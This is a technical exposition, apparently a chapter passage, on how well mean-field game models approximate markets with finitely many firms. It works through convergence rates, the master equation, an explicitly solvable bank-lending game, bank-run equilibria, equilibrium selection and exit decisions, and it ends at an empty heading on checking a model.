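$$J^N(b)-J^N(\alpha)=\big[J^N(b)-J^\infty(b)\big]+\big[J^\infty(b)-J^\infty(\alpha)\big]+\big[J^\infty(\alpha)-J^N(\alpha)\big].$$

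The middle bracket is never positive because $\alpha$ is optimal against the predicted distribution. So if the continuum payoff of every strategy is off by at most $\varepsilon_N$, a firm gains at most $2\varepsilon_N$ by deviating.

The usual way to bound $\varepsilon_N$ is to compare each firm with an imaginary copy that has the same starting state and random shocks but faces the predicted distribution instead of the actual one. The copies are independent of one another, so their distribution differs from the prediction only by sampling noise. A real firm's state differs from its copy's only because the actual distribution differs from the predicted one, and over a fixed horizon this gap stays of the same order as the sampling noise. A deviating firm makes up only $1/N$ of the distribution, and its rivals don't react to the deviation because a mean-field strategy depends only on the date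 and the firm's own state.

If payoffs and transitions change at most in proportion to changes in the distribution (the Lipschitz condition), this argument typically gives a deviation gain of order $1/\sqrt N$. *On Approximate Nash Equilibria in Mean Field Games* (Djete and Touzi, 2026) recounts that Huang and colleagues proved this rate for a broad class of nonlinear games. The rate is conservative because the argument does not use the cancellation that smooth payoffs allow.

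Some published rates are much slower. *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?* (Yardim, Goldman and He, 2024) compares published results and lists Carmona and Delarue's 2013 bound as of order $N^{-1/(d+4)}$, where $d$ is the number of variables that describe a firm. Halving this bound takes 32 times as many firms with one variable and 128 times as many with three.

The error can shrink more slowly when more variables describe each firm, because a sample of firms covers a space of many dimensions thinly. For particles that follow a rule and don't optimise, Cardaliaguet, Delarue and colleagues (2015), in *The master equation and the convergence problem in mean field games*, quote the standard result that the error is of order $N^{-1/2}$ in one dimension and $N^{-1/d}$ in $d \geq 3$ dimensions. These bounds cover payoffs that depend on the whole distribution. In many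 markets, rivals matter only through an average such as total output per firm, and the error in an average is of order $1/\sqrt N$ however many variables describe each firm.

Most approximation theorems also bound only the expected gain, averaged over firms' starting positions. An average gain of 1 percent of profit could mean that every firm can gain 1 percent, or that one firm in a hundred can double its profit. Radner introduced approximate equilibria explicitly for static games with oligopoly in mind, and required that no player gain more than $\varepsilon$. Djete and Touzi prove a similar guarantee for mean-field strategies by showing that the largest gain, over all firms and all starting positions, goes to zero as the number of firms $n$ grows. They assume that payoffs and transitions respond little even when a few firms have extreme positions. Under the more common Lipschitz condition,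 they prove the result for firms that start within a distance $n^\delta$ of the centre. The excluded region shrinks as the market grows, but in an industry with a few very large firms it may contain the firms an analyst cares about most.

### A lending game with exact solutions

Carmona, Fouque and Sun (2013), in *Mean Field Games and Systemic Risk*, built a model of bank lending that has explicit solutions for every $N$, so nobody needs a bound to find the error. Let $X^i$ be the logarithm of bank $i$'s reserves and $\bar X$ the average over all $N$ banks, including $i$. The bank chooses a rate $\alpha^i$ at which it borrows from a central bank, or lends if the rate is negative:

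$$dX^i=\big[a(\bar X-X^i)+\alpha^i\big]dt+\sigma\,dW^i .$$

The term with $a$ represents ordinary lending between banks, and $W^i$ is the bank's own random shock. Each bank minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\int_0^T\Big[\tfrac12(\alpha^i)^2+\tfrac{\epsilon}{2}(\bar X-X^i)^2\Big]dt ,$$

so it pays for borrowing or lending and for being away from the average. In the full model there are also common shocks, a final cost and an extra incentive to borrow, $q$, all of which are zero here.

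In each equilibrium, a bank closes its gap to the average at a rate proportional to the gap, $\alpha^i=k(\bar X-X^i)$. For the open-loop equilibrium $k=(1-\tfrac1N)\phi$, and for the feedback equilibrium $k=(1-\tfrac1N)\eta$, where

$$\dot\phi=2a\phi+\Big(1-\frac1N\Big)\phi^2-\epsilon,\qquad \dot\eta=2a\eta+\Big(1-\frac1{N^2}\Big)\eta^2-\epsilon .$$

In the continuum both equations become $\dot\eta=2a\eta+\eta^2-\epsilon$, and $k=\eta$. (For positive $q$, the open-loop equation in the paper needs a correction: the coefficient of $\phi$ should be $2(a+q)-q/N$, because the rivals' borrowing doesn't respond to a deviation.)

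Far from the end date the coefficients are almost constant, so setting their time derivatives to zero leaves quadratic equations. With $a=1$, $\epsilon=8$ and $\sigma=1$, the continuum equation is $\eta^2+2\eta-8=0$, which gives $k=2$. A bank's expected cost is then exactly 1 per unit of time.

| | 5 banks | 10 banks | 100 banks | Continuum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-loop $k$ | 1.720 | 1.864 | 1.987 | 2 |
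| Feedback $k$ | 1.622 | 1.806 | 1.980 | 2 |
| Cost per unit of time, feedback equilibrium | 0.811 | 0.903 | 0.990 | 1 |
| Cost per unit of time if all banks use $k=2$ | 0.800 | 0.900 | 0.990 | 1 |
| Deviation gain if all banks use $k=2$, as a share of cost | 1.5% | 0.36% | 0.0034% | 0 |
| Standard deviation of average reserves after one unit of time | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0 |

The continuum overstates feedback lending by 23 percent with five banks, 11 percent with ten and 1 percent with a hundred, so this error shrinks as $1/N$. The deviation gain shrinks as $1/N^2$, as in Example B of the Cournot models, because each bank's cost is curved in its own choice. With five banks, the continuum strategy is far from a bank's best reply of 1.576, but switching to that reply would save the bank only 1.5 percent of its cost.

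The two equilibria differ because of how rivals react. When one bank falls behind under feedback strategies, the average dips, which leaves the other banks slightly above it, so they lend. Their lending moves the average towards the bank that fell behind and closes part of its gap, so each bank borrows or lends a little less itself. For large $N$, $k$ is about $2-1.33/N$ under open-loop strategies and $2-2/N$ under feedback strategies, so a third of the feedback correction comes from rivals' reactions. *Applications of Mean Field Games in Financial Engineering and Economic Theory* (2020) adds that the equilibrium of each type is unique for every $N$ and that both converge to the single mean-field equilibrium. All banks would be slightly better off if they all used $k=2$, since their combined cost would be lower than in the feedback equilibrium.

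These deviation gains assume that banks observe the actual average, as Carmona and colleagues also assume. Banks could instead all use the average predicted by the continuum, which is zero, and set $\alpha^i=-2X^i$. The two rules are identical in the continuum, but with finitely many banks the actual average fluctuates around zero with a standard deviation of $0.5/\sqrt N$. A bank that observed it would choose a rate that differs by about $1.2\bar X$, or $0.6/\sqrt N$ in a typical period, and would lower its cost by about $0.18/N$ per unit of time. With 100 banks the reduction is 0.18 percent of the bank's cost, more than fifty times the gain in the table. In this example, ignoring sampling noise therefore raises a bank's cost more than ignoring its own influence does, and the increase shrinks at the rate $1/N$ that the heuristic predicts for smooth payoffs.

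### Why feedback makes convergence hard to prove

In the lending game, one can solve for the equilibria and check directly that they converge. Finite games generally can't be solved explicitly, so a convergence proof has to work without formulas for the equilibria. With open-loop strategies, a firm's influence on each rival is small by construction. But with feedback strategies, the value of firm $i$ depends on every rival's position, each rival's strategy depends on firm $i$'s position, and the same system of equations determines all the values and strategies.

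Cardaliaguet and colleagues call this the Nash system. It consists of $N$ coupled equations, one for each firm's expected cost $v^i$, and each $v^i$ is a function of the positions of all $N$ firms. Convergence would be easy to prove if one could show in advance that moving firm $j$ changes $v^i$ by order $1/N$. But no such estimates were available for solutions of the Nash system, and the convergence question, which Lasry and Lions had raised in their first papers, stayed open except in special cases.

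In one of those cases, each firm has finitely many possible states, such as quality levels. In *Continuous time finite state mean field games* (2012), Gomes, Mohr and Souza proved convergence at the rate $1/\sqrt N$ without any monotonicity condition, but only over a sufficiently short horizon.

### The master equation

Cardaliaguet and colleagues worked without the missing estimates by starting from the limit. Let $U(t,x,m)$ be the expected cost from date $t$ onwards of a firm at $x$ when the distribution is $m$. An ordinary mean-field solution gives this cost only along the predicted path of the distribution, whereas $U$ gives it for every distribution the industry might reach. To find $U(t,x,m)$, one solves the mean-field game that starts from $m$ at date $t$ and takes the cost of a firm at $x$.

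The function $U$ solves the master equation. Without common shocks it is

$$-\partial_tU-\Delta_xU+H(x,D_xU)-\int \mathrm{div}_y\,D_mU\,dm(y)+\int D_mU\cdot D_pH(y,D_xU)\,dm(y)=F(x,m).$$

Here $F$ is the running cost due to the firm's position and the distribution, and $H$ summarises the firm's best choice given how its cost varies with its position. The derivative $D_mU(t,x,m,y)$ measures how the cost of a firm at $x$ changes when rivals near $y$ move slightly. Without the two integrals, the equation would describe a single firm's ordinary optimisation problem. The first integral accounts for the rivals' random movements and the second for the movements they choose.

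The proof then inserts this solution into the finite game. Define a trial cost for firm $i$,

$$u^i(t,x_1,\dots,x_N)=U(t,x_i,m^{-i}),$$

where $m^{-i}$ is the distribution of its $N-1$ rivals. Differentiating gives

$$D_{x_j}u^i=\frac{1}{N-1}D_mU(t,x_i,m^{-i},x_j),$$

so in the trial solution each rival has an influence of order $1/N$, which was the estimate missing for the true one. Adding up over the rivals turns the sums in the Nash system into the integrals of the master equation, with two discrepancies. The second derivative with respect to $x_j$ contains an extra term of order $1/(N-1)^2$, and $N-1$ such terms add up to order $1/N$. Also, rival $j$ responds to the distribution of its own rivals, $m^{-j}$, while the master equation uses $m^{-i}$. These distributions differ by one firm, which again makes a difference of order $1/N$ in total. The trial costs therefore solve the Nash system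 up to a residual of order $1/N$.

A stability argument converts the small residual into a small error in costs:

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\big|v^i(t,x_1,\dots,x_N)-U(t,x_i,m^N)\big|\le\frac CN ,$$

where $m^N$ is the distribution of all $N$ firms. The lending game matches this rate exactly. Its feedback cost is 0.903 per unit of time with ten banks and 0.990 with a hundred, against 1 in the continuum. As the bound is on an average over firms, it would allow one firm to have an error that never shrinks, provided the others' errors were small enough.

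Cardaliaguet and colleagues prove a much slower rate for the firms' actual paths. They compare each firm with a twin that follows the mean-field strategy, and bound the expected largest distance between their paths by $C N^{-1/(d+8)}$. With one variable per firm, halving this bound requires 512 times as many firms. The slow rate probably comes from the method of proof, since the corresponding distance in the lending game is of order $1/\sqrt N$.

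The theorem assumes smooth costs and, for convenience, positions that lie on a circle or its equivalent in more dimensions. It allows common shocks. The proof uses the monotonicity condition only to guarantee that the master equation has a smooth solution. But *On the convergence problem in Mean Field Games* (2018) points out that a well-behaved solution of the master equation implies a unique mean-field equilibrium from every starting date and distribution. This method therefore can't be used for games with several equilibria.

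### Fluctuations, and convergence without a rate

The master equation also describes how the actual industry fluctuates around the prediction. In *From the master equation to mean field game limit theory* (2019), Delarue, Lacker and Ramanan proved a central limit theorem for feedback equilibria. The gap between the actual and predicted distributions, multiplied by $\sqrt N$, converges to a random process that solves a linear equation. The proof replaces the equilibrium with a simpler system in which each firm reads its strategy from $U$ at the actual distribution. Own influence makes the two systems differ, but only by order $1/N$, so the difference vanishes even after multiplication by $\sqrt N$. An analyst can therefore put a confidence band around a continuum forecast without solving the finite game.

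In the lending game, if banks watch the actual average, borrowing and lending cancel across banks, so average reserves after time $t$ have a standard deviation of exactly $\sigma\sqrt{t/N}$. Carmona and colleagues use this to compute the probability of a systemic event, in which average reserves fall to a default level. With independent shocks, $\sigma=1$ and a default level of $-0.7$, the probability within one unit of time is 12 percent for five banks, 2.7 percent for ten and about $3\times10^{-12}$ for a hundred. In the continuum model, the probability is zero. For rare events like this one, the approximation's quality changes much faster with $N$ than a rate of $1/N$ or $1/\sqrt N$ would suggest.

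A compactness argument can prove convergence without a smooth solution of the master equation, but it gives no rate. Fischer describes each $N$-firm equilibrium by the joint distribution of the firms' paths, choices and shocks. Under mild conditions, any sequence of such distributions has a convergent subsequence, and its limit obeys the dynamics of the continuum. The limit is also optimal. If some strategy did better against it, one firm in each finite game could switch to that strategy and, for large $N$, would gain, which contradicts equilibrium.

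Fischer's proof covers only open-loop strategies and requires the limiting path of the distribution to be non-random. Lacker's results lift both restrictions and allow several equilibria, but an analyst can't use them to determine whether 50 firms are enough.

### Games of price and quantity competition

In the games above, rivals affect a firm through their positions, such as quality or reserves. In a Cournot or price-setting market, they affect it through their current choices. Economists call the limit of such a game an extended mean-field game or a mean-field game of controls. This case is harder because a firm's best output depends on its rivals' outputs at the same moment, and their outputs depend on that firm's output.

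Recent work has established rates for these games too. Bayraktar and Horikawa (2026), in *Quantitative convergence rates for extended mean field games with volatility control*, compare each firm's open-loop equilibrium strategy $\alpha^{N,i}$ with the strategy $\alpha^i$ of a twin in the mean-field game, and prove

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\mathbb{E}\int_0^T|\alpha_t^{N,i}-\alpha_t^i|^2\,dt\le\frac CN .$$

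The bound is on squared differences, so the strategies themselves differ by at most about $1/\sqrt N$. If each firm's own influence on the industry were the only source of error, the differences would be of order $1/N$, as in Example B, and the squared differences of order $1/N^2$. The slower rate also allows for sampling noise, which makes the industry that real firms respond to differ from the prediction. The result also covers common shocks and firms that choose how much risk to take.

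According to Bayraktar and Horikawa, Laurière and Tangpi derived the first rates for such games, and Possamaï and Tangpi then obtained rates for feedback equilibria. For long horizons, both results require a strong force in the dynamics that pulls firms back when they drift apart. Bayraktar and Horikawa instead assume a monotonicity condition on the game. *Quantitative convergence for displacement monotone Mean Field Games of control* (2025) also assumes a monotonicity condition and covers both feedback and open-loop equilibria.

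A one-period version of the condition is easy to check for the Cournot examples. Take two possible patterns of output across firms, $q$ and $q'$, and multiply the difference in each firm's output by the resulting fall in its marginal profit. In Example B the average of this product is

$$2\,\mathbb{E}(q-q')^2+e\,\big(\mathbb{E}q-\mathbb{E}q'\big)^2 ,$$

which is positive whenever the patterns differ and $e>-2$, so the condition holds for competing products and even for mild complements. In Example A the average is only $b(\mathbb{E}q-\mathbb{E}q')^2$. It is zero whenever total output is the same, however differently the firms divide it. The condition then pins down total output and the price, but no theorem could give a rate for individual outputs, because the continuum doesn't determine them.

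### How the constants grow with the horizon

All these rates hide a constant $C$, which depends on how long the game lasts. Yardim and colleagues make the dependence explicit for games with finitely many states and $H$ periods. Let $L$ measure how strongly the transitions amplify errors: if two industries differ by a small amount this period and all firms follow the same strategy, they differ by at most $L$ times as much in the next. Each period adds fresh sampling noise of order $1/\sqrt N$ and multiplies the old error by up to $L$, so after $h$ periods the error is at most of order

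$$\frac{1+L+L^2+\dots+L^{h-1}}{\sqrt N}.$$

With payoffs between 0 and 1 per period, they show that the deviation gain from the mean-field strategy is at most of order

$$\frac{H^2(1-L^H)}{(1-L)\sqrt N},\qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{H^3}{\sqrt N}\ \text{ if } L=1 .$$

If $L$ is above one, the bound grows exponentially with the horizon. Even with $L=1$ it is very loose. A firm can earn at most $H$ in total, so in a 20-period game the bound is of order $400/\sqrt N$ as a share of that total. Ignoring constants, it is uninformative unless there are more than 160,000 firms. Such a bound is evidence of how fast the error shrinks and which market features can make it large, but it greatly overstates the error in a well-behaved market.

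The exponential growth does occur in some games. Yardim and colleagues construct one in which each firm is on the left or the right, and half start on each side. In every round, which lasts two periods, a firm picks one of two actions and then moves to a side at random. The probability of going right depends only on how many firms were already there, and it exaggerates any majority. In the continuum, the split stays exactly even, and the only equilibrium is to pick the two actions with equal probability. With finitely many firms, chance produces a small majority, each round makes it about five times larger, and soon all the firms are on the same side. A firm can then gain by no longer picking its actions at random. Unless $N$ is at least of order $2^H$, this gain is proportional to $H$, which makes it a fixed fraction of everything the firm could earn.

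With a million firms, the initial imbalance is around one part in a thousand. It grows fivefold each round, so it reaches full size after four or five rounds, or about nine periods. A thousand times as many firms would delay this by only about four periods. A market where customers flock to whichever product has a small lead might behave similarly.

In this game, the limits in time and in $N$ don't commute. The deviation gain goes to zero as the number of firms grows over a fixed horizon, but the gain per period doesn't go to zero as the horizon grows with a fixed number of firms, however large. Yardim and colleagues note that over a long horizon $H$, some other strategy, the same in every round, has an average deviation gain per period of at most order $(\log N)/H$. The firms settle into a stable pattern that the continuum model doesn't capture.

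Even in the lending game, the limits in $N$ and $t$ don't commute, though the consequences are milder. The standard deviation of average reserves, $\sigma\sqrt{t/N}$, goes to zero as $N$ grows and to infinity as $t$ grows, so a continuum forecast of average reserves fails at times of order $N$. The continuum strategies are still nearly optimal, because banks care only about their gap to the average and close it at a steady rate.

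### What discounting and monotonicity restore

Discounting helps by giving less weight to the later periods, when errors are largest. Whether it helps enough depends on how fast the errors grow. In a discounted version of the left-right game, Yardim and colleagues use an imbalance that at least doubles every two periods, while the discount factor $\gamma$ reduces the weight of payoffs by $\gamma^2$. The weighted error thus grows by a factor of $2\gamma^2$. If $\gamma$ is below about 0.71, this factor is less than one and the total stays of order $1/\sqrt N$. For larger $\gamma$ the later periods dominate, and the deviation gain is at least of order

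$$N^{-\log_2(1/\gamma)} .$$

Halving this takes about 96 times as many firms with $\gamma=0.9$ and about 12,000 times as many with $\gamma=0.95$. As $\gamma$ approaches one, the exponent goes to zero, and in the limit adding firms does not help. Discounting by 5 percent a year therefore does little to limit the error if errors in the market double every two years.

The rate is again $1/\sqrt N$ for any discount factor if the transitions never amplify errors, that is, if $L$ is at most one. Yardim and colleagues then bound the deviation gain by a constant times $(1-\gamma)^{-3}/\sqrt N$. The condition holds when a firm's transitions depend only on its own state and action, even if rivals affect its profit. The quality-ladder model of Weintraub and colleagues satisfies it, since whether a firm moves up depends only on its own investment and luck. A model in which firms learn from their rivals'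 discoveries may violate the condition. An analyst can check by perturbing the distribution slightly, holding the strategy fixed, and simulating a few periods to see whether the perturbation grows.

Monotonicity works through incentives instead of transitions. When crowding makes a choice less attractive, firms that see too many rivals making it choose it less often, which tends to correct a chance imbalance. Cardaliaguet and colleagues use monotonicity to prove that the solution of the master equation stays smooth over any finite horizon; without it, they can guarantee smoothness only over short horizons. They expect their results to extend without much difficulty to discounted games with an infinite horizon. But the condition restricts payoffs, so it cannot by itself rule out transitions that amplify errors when firms' strategies don't respond to the actual distribution. Mean-field strategies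 don't respond to it, because they depend only on the date and the firm's own state. In a long game with such transitions, firms would do better to use the strategy given by $U$, which also depends on the actual distribution.

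## Checking for several equilibria and for all-or-nothing decisions

A convergence rate helps only if the analyst knows which equilibrium the finite market approaches. The monotonicity condition ensures that there is at most one mean-field equilibrium. Without it, there may be several, and firms in a real market could be playing any of them or, in some cases, none.

### What the monotonicity condition tests

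In terms of profit, the condition is

$$\sum_x \big(\pi(x,m)-\pi(x,m')\big)\,(m_x-m'_x)\;\le\;0$$

for any two distributions $m$ and $m'$, where $m_x$ is the share of firms at $x$. Suppose firms operate in the north or the south, and a firm's profit is 10 minus 8 times the share of firms in its region. If a tenth of all firms move from north to south, northern profit rises by 0.8 and southern profit falls by 0.8, so the sum is $-0.16$ and the condition holds. If firms benefit from company, with a profit of 10 plus 8 times the share, the sum is $+0.16$ and it fails.

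For Cournot competition, let $x$ be a firm's capacity and let the price $p(K)$ depend on average capacity $K$. The sum reduces to $(p(K)-p(K'))(K-K')$, which is never positive if demand slopes downward. Network effects, the adoption of a common standard and bank runs reverse the sign, because a choice becomes more attractive as it becomes more common.

The uniqueness proof is short when rivals affect a firm's profit but not its transitions. Suppose there are two equilibria, with strategies $\alpha$ and $\alpha'$ and distributions $m$ and $m'$. Facing $m$, a firm does at least as well with $\alpha$ as with $\alpha'$, and facing $m'$ the reverse is true. Adding the two inequalities cancels the investment costs and leaves

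$$\sum_t\beta^t\sum_x\big(\pi(x,m_t)-\pi(x,m'_t)\big)\big(m_t(x)-m'_t(x)\big)\ge 0 .$$

If the monotonicity condition holds strictly, this is impossible unless the two distributions are the same.

There can be several equilibria even when rivals' progress hurts every firm. Let $K$ be the share of firms that have upgraded, and suppose a firm earns $10-5K$ without the upgrade and $10-4K$ with it. Both profits fall as $K$ rises, but the gain from upgrading, which equals $K$, rises. If an upgrade costs 0.5, there is an equilibrium in which nobody upgrades and each firm earns 10, and another in which every firm upgrades and earns 5.5 after paying for it. An analyst should therefore check how rivals' choices change the *difference* in profit between one position and another.

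The main alternative is displacement monotonicity, which compares marginal profits instead of profits. The one-period check of Cournot Examples A and B was a check of this kind, and mild complements passed it. With $e=-1$, Example B fails the first condition because the sum is positive. It still satisfies displacement monotonicity because each firm's marginal profit falls quickly as its own output rises. The first condition, however, doesn't require diminishing returns.

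These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Cecchin and Fischer also prove uniqueness without assuming monotonicity for games with finitely many states and a short enough horizon. A model that fails every known condition may still have only one equilibrium, but the analyst has to check.

### A bank run with three equilibria

In *Convergence to the Mean Field Game Limit*, Nutz, San Martin and Tan (2019) study a game in which each of $n$ depositors decides when to leave a bank that pays interest at rate $r$. Depositor $i$ believes that the bank fails at rate $Y^i_t+c\rho$, where $Y^i_t$ is a private signal that never decreases and $\rho$ is the number of other depositors who have left, divided by $n$. A depositor who leaves before the bank fails keeps the deposit and the interest, and one who does not loses everything. Each depositor does best to leave as soon as the perceived failure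 rate reaches $r$.

In the continuum, let $F_t$ be the cumulative distribution of signals at date $t$. If a share $u$ has left, the share that wants to be out is

$$R(u)=1-F_t(r-cu),$$

and in equilibrium $R(u)=u$. In one of the paper's examples, $r=c=1$ and the signals lie between 0 and 1, with a tent-shaped density that peaks at one half. Then $R(u)=2u^2$ up to one half and $R(u)=1-2(1-u)^2$ above it, so there are three equilibria: nobody leaves, half leave or everybody leaves.

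With $n$ depositors, an equilibrium forms in steps. Anyone whose perceived failure rate has reached $r$ leaves, which may raise other depositors' perceived rates to $r$. Once nobody else is forced out, a group may still be able to leave together, because each member's departure justifies the others'. The rules of the game don't determine whether the group leaves, so the finite game usually has several equilibria too.

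Nutz and colleagues use the way $R$ meets the 45-degree line to determine which mean-field equilibria are limits of finite-game equilibria. A crossing is *transversal* if $R$ passes through the line instead of just touching it. Some finite-game equilibria converge to the crossing if $R$ is flatter than the line there, as at 0 and 1 in the example, but none do if $R$ is steeper, as at one half.

The slope of $R$ at a crossing is $\alpha=c f$, where $f$ is the density of signals among depositors who are close to indifferent. For exactly $k$ depositors to leave in equilibrium, nobody's signal can lie between $r-ck/n$ and $r-c(k-1)/n$. A depositor with such a signal would regret leaving after having left, and regret staying after having stayed. This interval contains $\alpha$ signals on average, so it is empty with probability about $e^{-\alpha}$. The expected number of equilibria near the crossing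 works out at

$$\frac{e^{-\alpha}}{|1-\alpha|}.$$

At one half in the example, $\alpha=2$, so by the formula an equilibrium exists there for at most 13.5 percent of draws of the signals, however large $n$ is. In simulations with 10,000 depositors, the figure was about 12.5 percent. It is this low partly because of the assumption that depositors don't count themselves among those who have left. If they do, another formula in the paper gives a probability of 59 percent.

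Yet the equilibrium at one half passes the test of a small deviation gain. If all depositors with signals above one half leave, the share that leaves differs from one half by about 0.005 when $n$ is 10,000. Only depositors with signals within about 0.005 of one half choose wrongly, and they lose little by it. A small deviation gain therefore doesn't show that an exact equilibrium is nearby.

When $R$ only touches the line, the outcome can stay random. Take $r=c=1$ again and let each signal be 2 or one half, with equal probability. The continuum has an equilibrium in which only the half with the high signal leave. In the finite game, if fewer than half the depositors draw the high signal, it is possible that only they leave. If half or more draw it, everyone must leave. Even in the equilibrium with the fewest departures, a full run therefore happens about half the time, however many depositors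 there are. Exact tangency is a coincidence that an arbitrarily small shift in the signals removes, but when a market is close to tangency, the forecast is reliable only for very large $n$.

Since $R$ has slope $cf$, there is only one equilibrium if $cf$ is below one everywhere, even though the game violates the monotonicity condition. The slope stays below one when depositors differ enough from one another relative to the strength of their influence. Nutz and colleagues show that every sequence of finite-game equilibria then converges to the single equilibrium.

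### Which equilibrium a large market approaches

In the bank game, letting $n$ grow eliminates the middle equilibrium but leaves both the run and the no-run equilibria. Some other games have a unique equilibrium when $n$ is finite, and letting $n$ grow then selects one of the limit game's several equilibria. *On the convergence problem in Mean Field Games* analyzes a game in which each player is in one of two states, such as a firm that uses standard A or standard B. A firm can switch at any rate $a$, at a cost of $a^2/2$ per unit of time. At the end date $T$, it receives a reward equal to its own standard's share of firms minus the other standard's share, so with 70 percent of firms on A, an A firm gets 0.4 and a B firm gets $-0.4$.

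Let $m_0$ be A's lead at the start. If $T$ is at most one half, switching in time is too expensive for expectations to matter much, and there is one mean-field equilibrium. If $T$ is above 2, there are three, even if every firm starts on the same standard. In between, there are three whenever

$$|m_0|<\frac{(2T-1)^2(T+4)}{27\,T}.$$

At $T=1$ the right-hand side is 0.185, so there are three equilibria if the leading standard starts with less than 59 percent of firms. The table lists the solutions to the paper's equations for $T=1$ when 55 percent of firms start on A. The third column shows whether repeated steps of the mean-field loop return to each equilibrium after a small change in the guess.

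| Final share on A | Average payoff, net of switching costs | Loop returns after a small change | Finite game converges to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84% | 0.317 | Yes | Yes |
| 44% | 0.002 | No | No |
| 23% | 0.149 | Yes | No |

The game has a single equilibrium for every finite $N$, and in it a firm that uses the majority standard never switches. The starting majority therefore only grows, and the finite games converge to the outcome in the first row. Firms' expected costs differ from the limit by at most a constant times $1/N$, but the constant goes to infinity as the start approaches an even split. If each of 100 firms starts on A with probability 0.55, there is a 13 percent chance that B starts with the majority, in which case the market moves towards B. With 1,000 firms the chance is below 0.1 percent. From an exactly even start, the paper's simulations are equally likely to end on either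 side.

All three rows give approximate Nash equilibria of the finite game, so we can't use an approximation theorem to choose between the forecasts of 84 percent and 23 percent. The finite games converge to the equilibrium with the lowest overall cost, which is average switching costs minus half the square of the final lead. The game's mean-field equations are also the conditions for minimising this cost. In the table, the equilibrium with the lowest overall cost also gives firms the highest average payoff.

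Markets do not always settle on the equilibrium that is best for the firms. In *Selection of equilibria in a linear quadratic mean-field game*, Delarue and Foguen Tchuendom (2018) compare three ways to choose among equilibria. The first takes the equilibrium with the lowest cost for the representative player. The second adds a common shock, which makes the equilibrium unique in their game, and then shrinks the shock to zero. The third takes the limit of the finite games as the number of players grows. The second and third methods lead to the same equilibria, but the first leads to a different one. An analyst predicting a finite market therefore has a reason not to rely on the lowest-cost rule, though the result covers only one class of games.

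### Finite-game equilibria with no counterpart in the continuum

Conversely, firms in a finite market may play an equilibrium that the continuum model doesn't contain. Graber (2025), in *A "Trembling Hand Perfect" Equilibrium*, constructs such cases for games where the distribution matters only through a single number.

One of them can be restated as a rule about emissions. If the average emissions of a firm's rivals end up below a benchmark, the firm pays a charge equal to its own emissions above the benchmark, or collects a credit if it is below. Cutting emissions by $d$ costs $d^2/2$, so a firm that expects the charge cuts by 1 and a firm that doesn't expect it cuts nothing. Five firms start 2 units above the benchmark and five start 1 unit below.

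If nobody cuts, the average is 0.5 and the charge doesn't apply. If everybody cuts, the average is $-0.5$ and the charge applies. Both are equilibria, and both have counterparts in the continuum. But there is a third equilibrium, in which only the five dirty firms cut. They end at 1 and the clean firms stay at $-1$, so the overall average is zero. A dirty firm correctly expects the charge because its nine rivals average $-1/9$, while a clean firm correctly expects no charge because its rivals average $+1/9$.

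The same split, with half the firms dirty, works for any even number of firms. It fails in the continuum because leaving out one firm doesn't change the average, so all firms face the same rule. Graber traces the problem to the jump in the rule at the benchmark. If the rule is continuous and bounded, finite-game equilibria approach mean-field equilibria. If it is unbounded, a game with a unique mean-field equilibrium can have additional finite-game equilibria in which half the players go one way and half the other, moving farther apart as $N$ grows.

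To choose among mean-field equilibria, Graber adapts the game theorist Reinhard Selten's idea that a credible equilibrium should survive small random mistakes. The method adds random errors to the firms' best paths, then shrinks those errors to zero. Under the emissions rule, it selects the equilibrium with the charge if the starting average is below 0.5 and the one without the charge if it is above 0.5. The ten firms start at exactly 0.5, so the method doesn't select an equilibrium for them. Graber stresses that other kinds of random error could lead to other choices, and that the number this method produces isn't always an equilibrium. It is best to treat the method as a modelling assumption about how firms make mistakes, and to say so explicitly.

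### Entry, exit and default

Entry, exit and default are all-or-nothing decisions, so a small change in the distribution of firms can produce a jump in behaviour. How large a jump depends on how many firms are close to the threshold. Suppose firms close when profit falls below a fixed cost, and that each closure hurts the survivors, perhaps because shared suppliers shut down. The share that closes then solves the same equation as in the bank game, with $\alpha$ equal to the strength of this effect times the density of firms near the threshold. If $\alpha$ is below one and chance raises the share that closes by $\delta$, the total change after all knock-on closures is about

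$$\frac{\delta}{1-\alpha}.$$

With 1,000 firms and a predicted closure rate of one half, sampling noise has a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points. If $\alpha=0.8$, knock-on effects raise the standard deviation of the actual closure rate to about 8 points. In an ordinary Cournot market, closures help the surviving firms, so $\alpha$ is negative and the knock-on effects reduce the noise.

Campi and Fischer (2016), in *N-player games and mean field games with absorption*, study games in which a player leaves for good on reaching a boundary, such as a default barrier, and only the survivors count in the distribution. They prove that a firm's gain from deviating from a mean-field strategy goes to zero as $N$ grows if the strategy varies continuously with the firm's state and every firm has its own random shocks throughout. The shocks matter because without them a slight push can change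 the probability of reaching the boundary from one to zero, rather than changing it gradually.

Their counterexample has no shocks after the start. Each firm begins at position $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability and can move up or down at a speed of at most 1 for two units of time. It can leave early only by being at position 2 at time 1, so a firm that starts at $+1$ has to move up at full speed from the beginning to do so. Leaving early brings that firm's total cost to 2.17, compared with at least 2.83 if it stays. A firm that stays does best by moving down the whole time, because a lower final position costs less.

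Each firm also has a fixed label, $+1$ or $-1$, drawn at random. All firms drift downward at a speed equal to the absolute value of the active firms' average label, capped at one quarter. In the continuum the labels average zero, so there is no drift, and firms that start at $+1$ climb and leave. With an odd number of firms the labels can't average zero, so there is some drift and every firm that climbs misses the exit, even if only by a tiny distance. Such a firm ends up 2 units higher than if it had moved down from the start, which adds $1/3$ to its cost.

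Half the firms start at $+1$ on average, so a firm that abandons the mean-field strategy before knowing its starting position saves one sixth, which is about 6 percent of its cost. This saving is the same for every odd $N$. Campi and Fischer state a lower bound of one twelfth. When $N$ is even, the labels cancel with probability 25 percent for ten firms and 8 percent for a hundred, and it also goes to zero as $N$ grows.

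An exit open at a single point and instant is artificial, but real markets have features that resemble it. For example, a regulator may check a capital requirement on one date, and many banks may plan to meet it by a narrow margin. Permanent effects of past exits are less of a problem on their own. In *N-player games and mean-field games with smooth dependence on past absorptions*, Campi, Ghio and Livieri (2019) let the fraction of players that have already left influence how the survivors move, and still find that the approximation error vanishes as $N$ grows.

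### How to check a model

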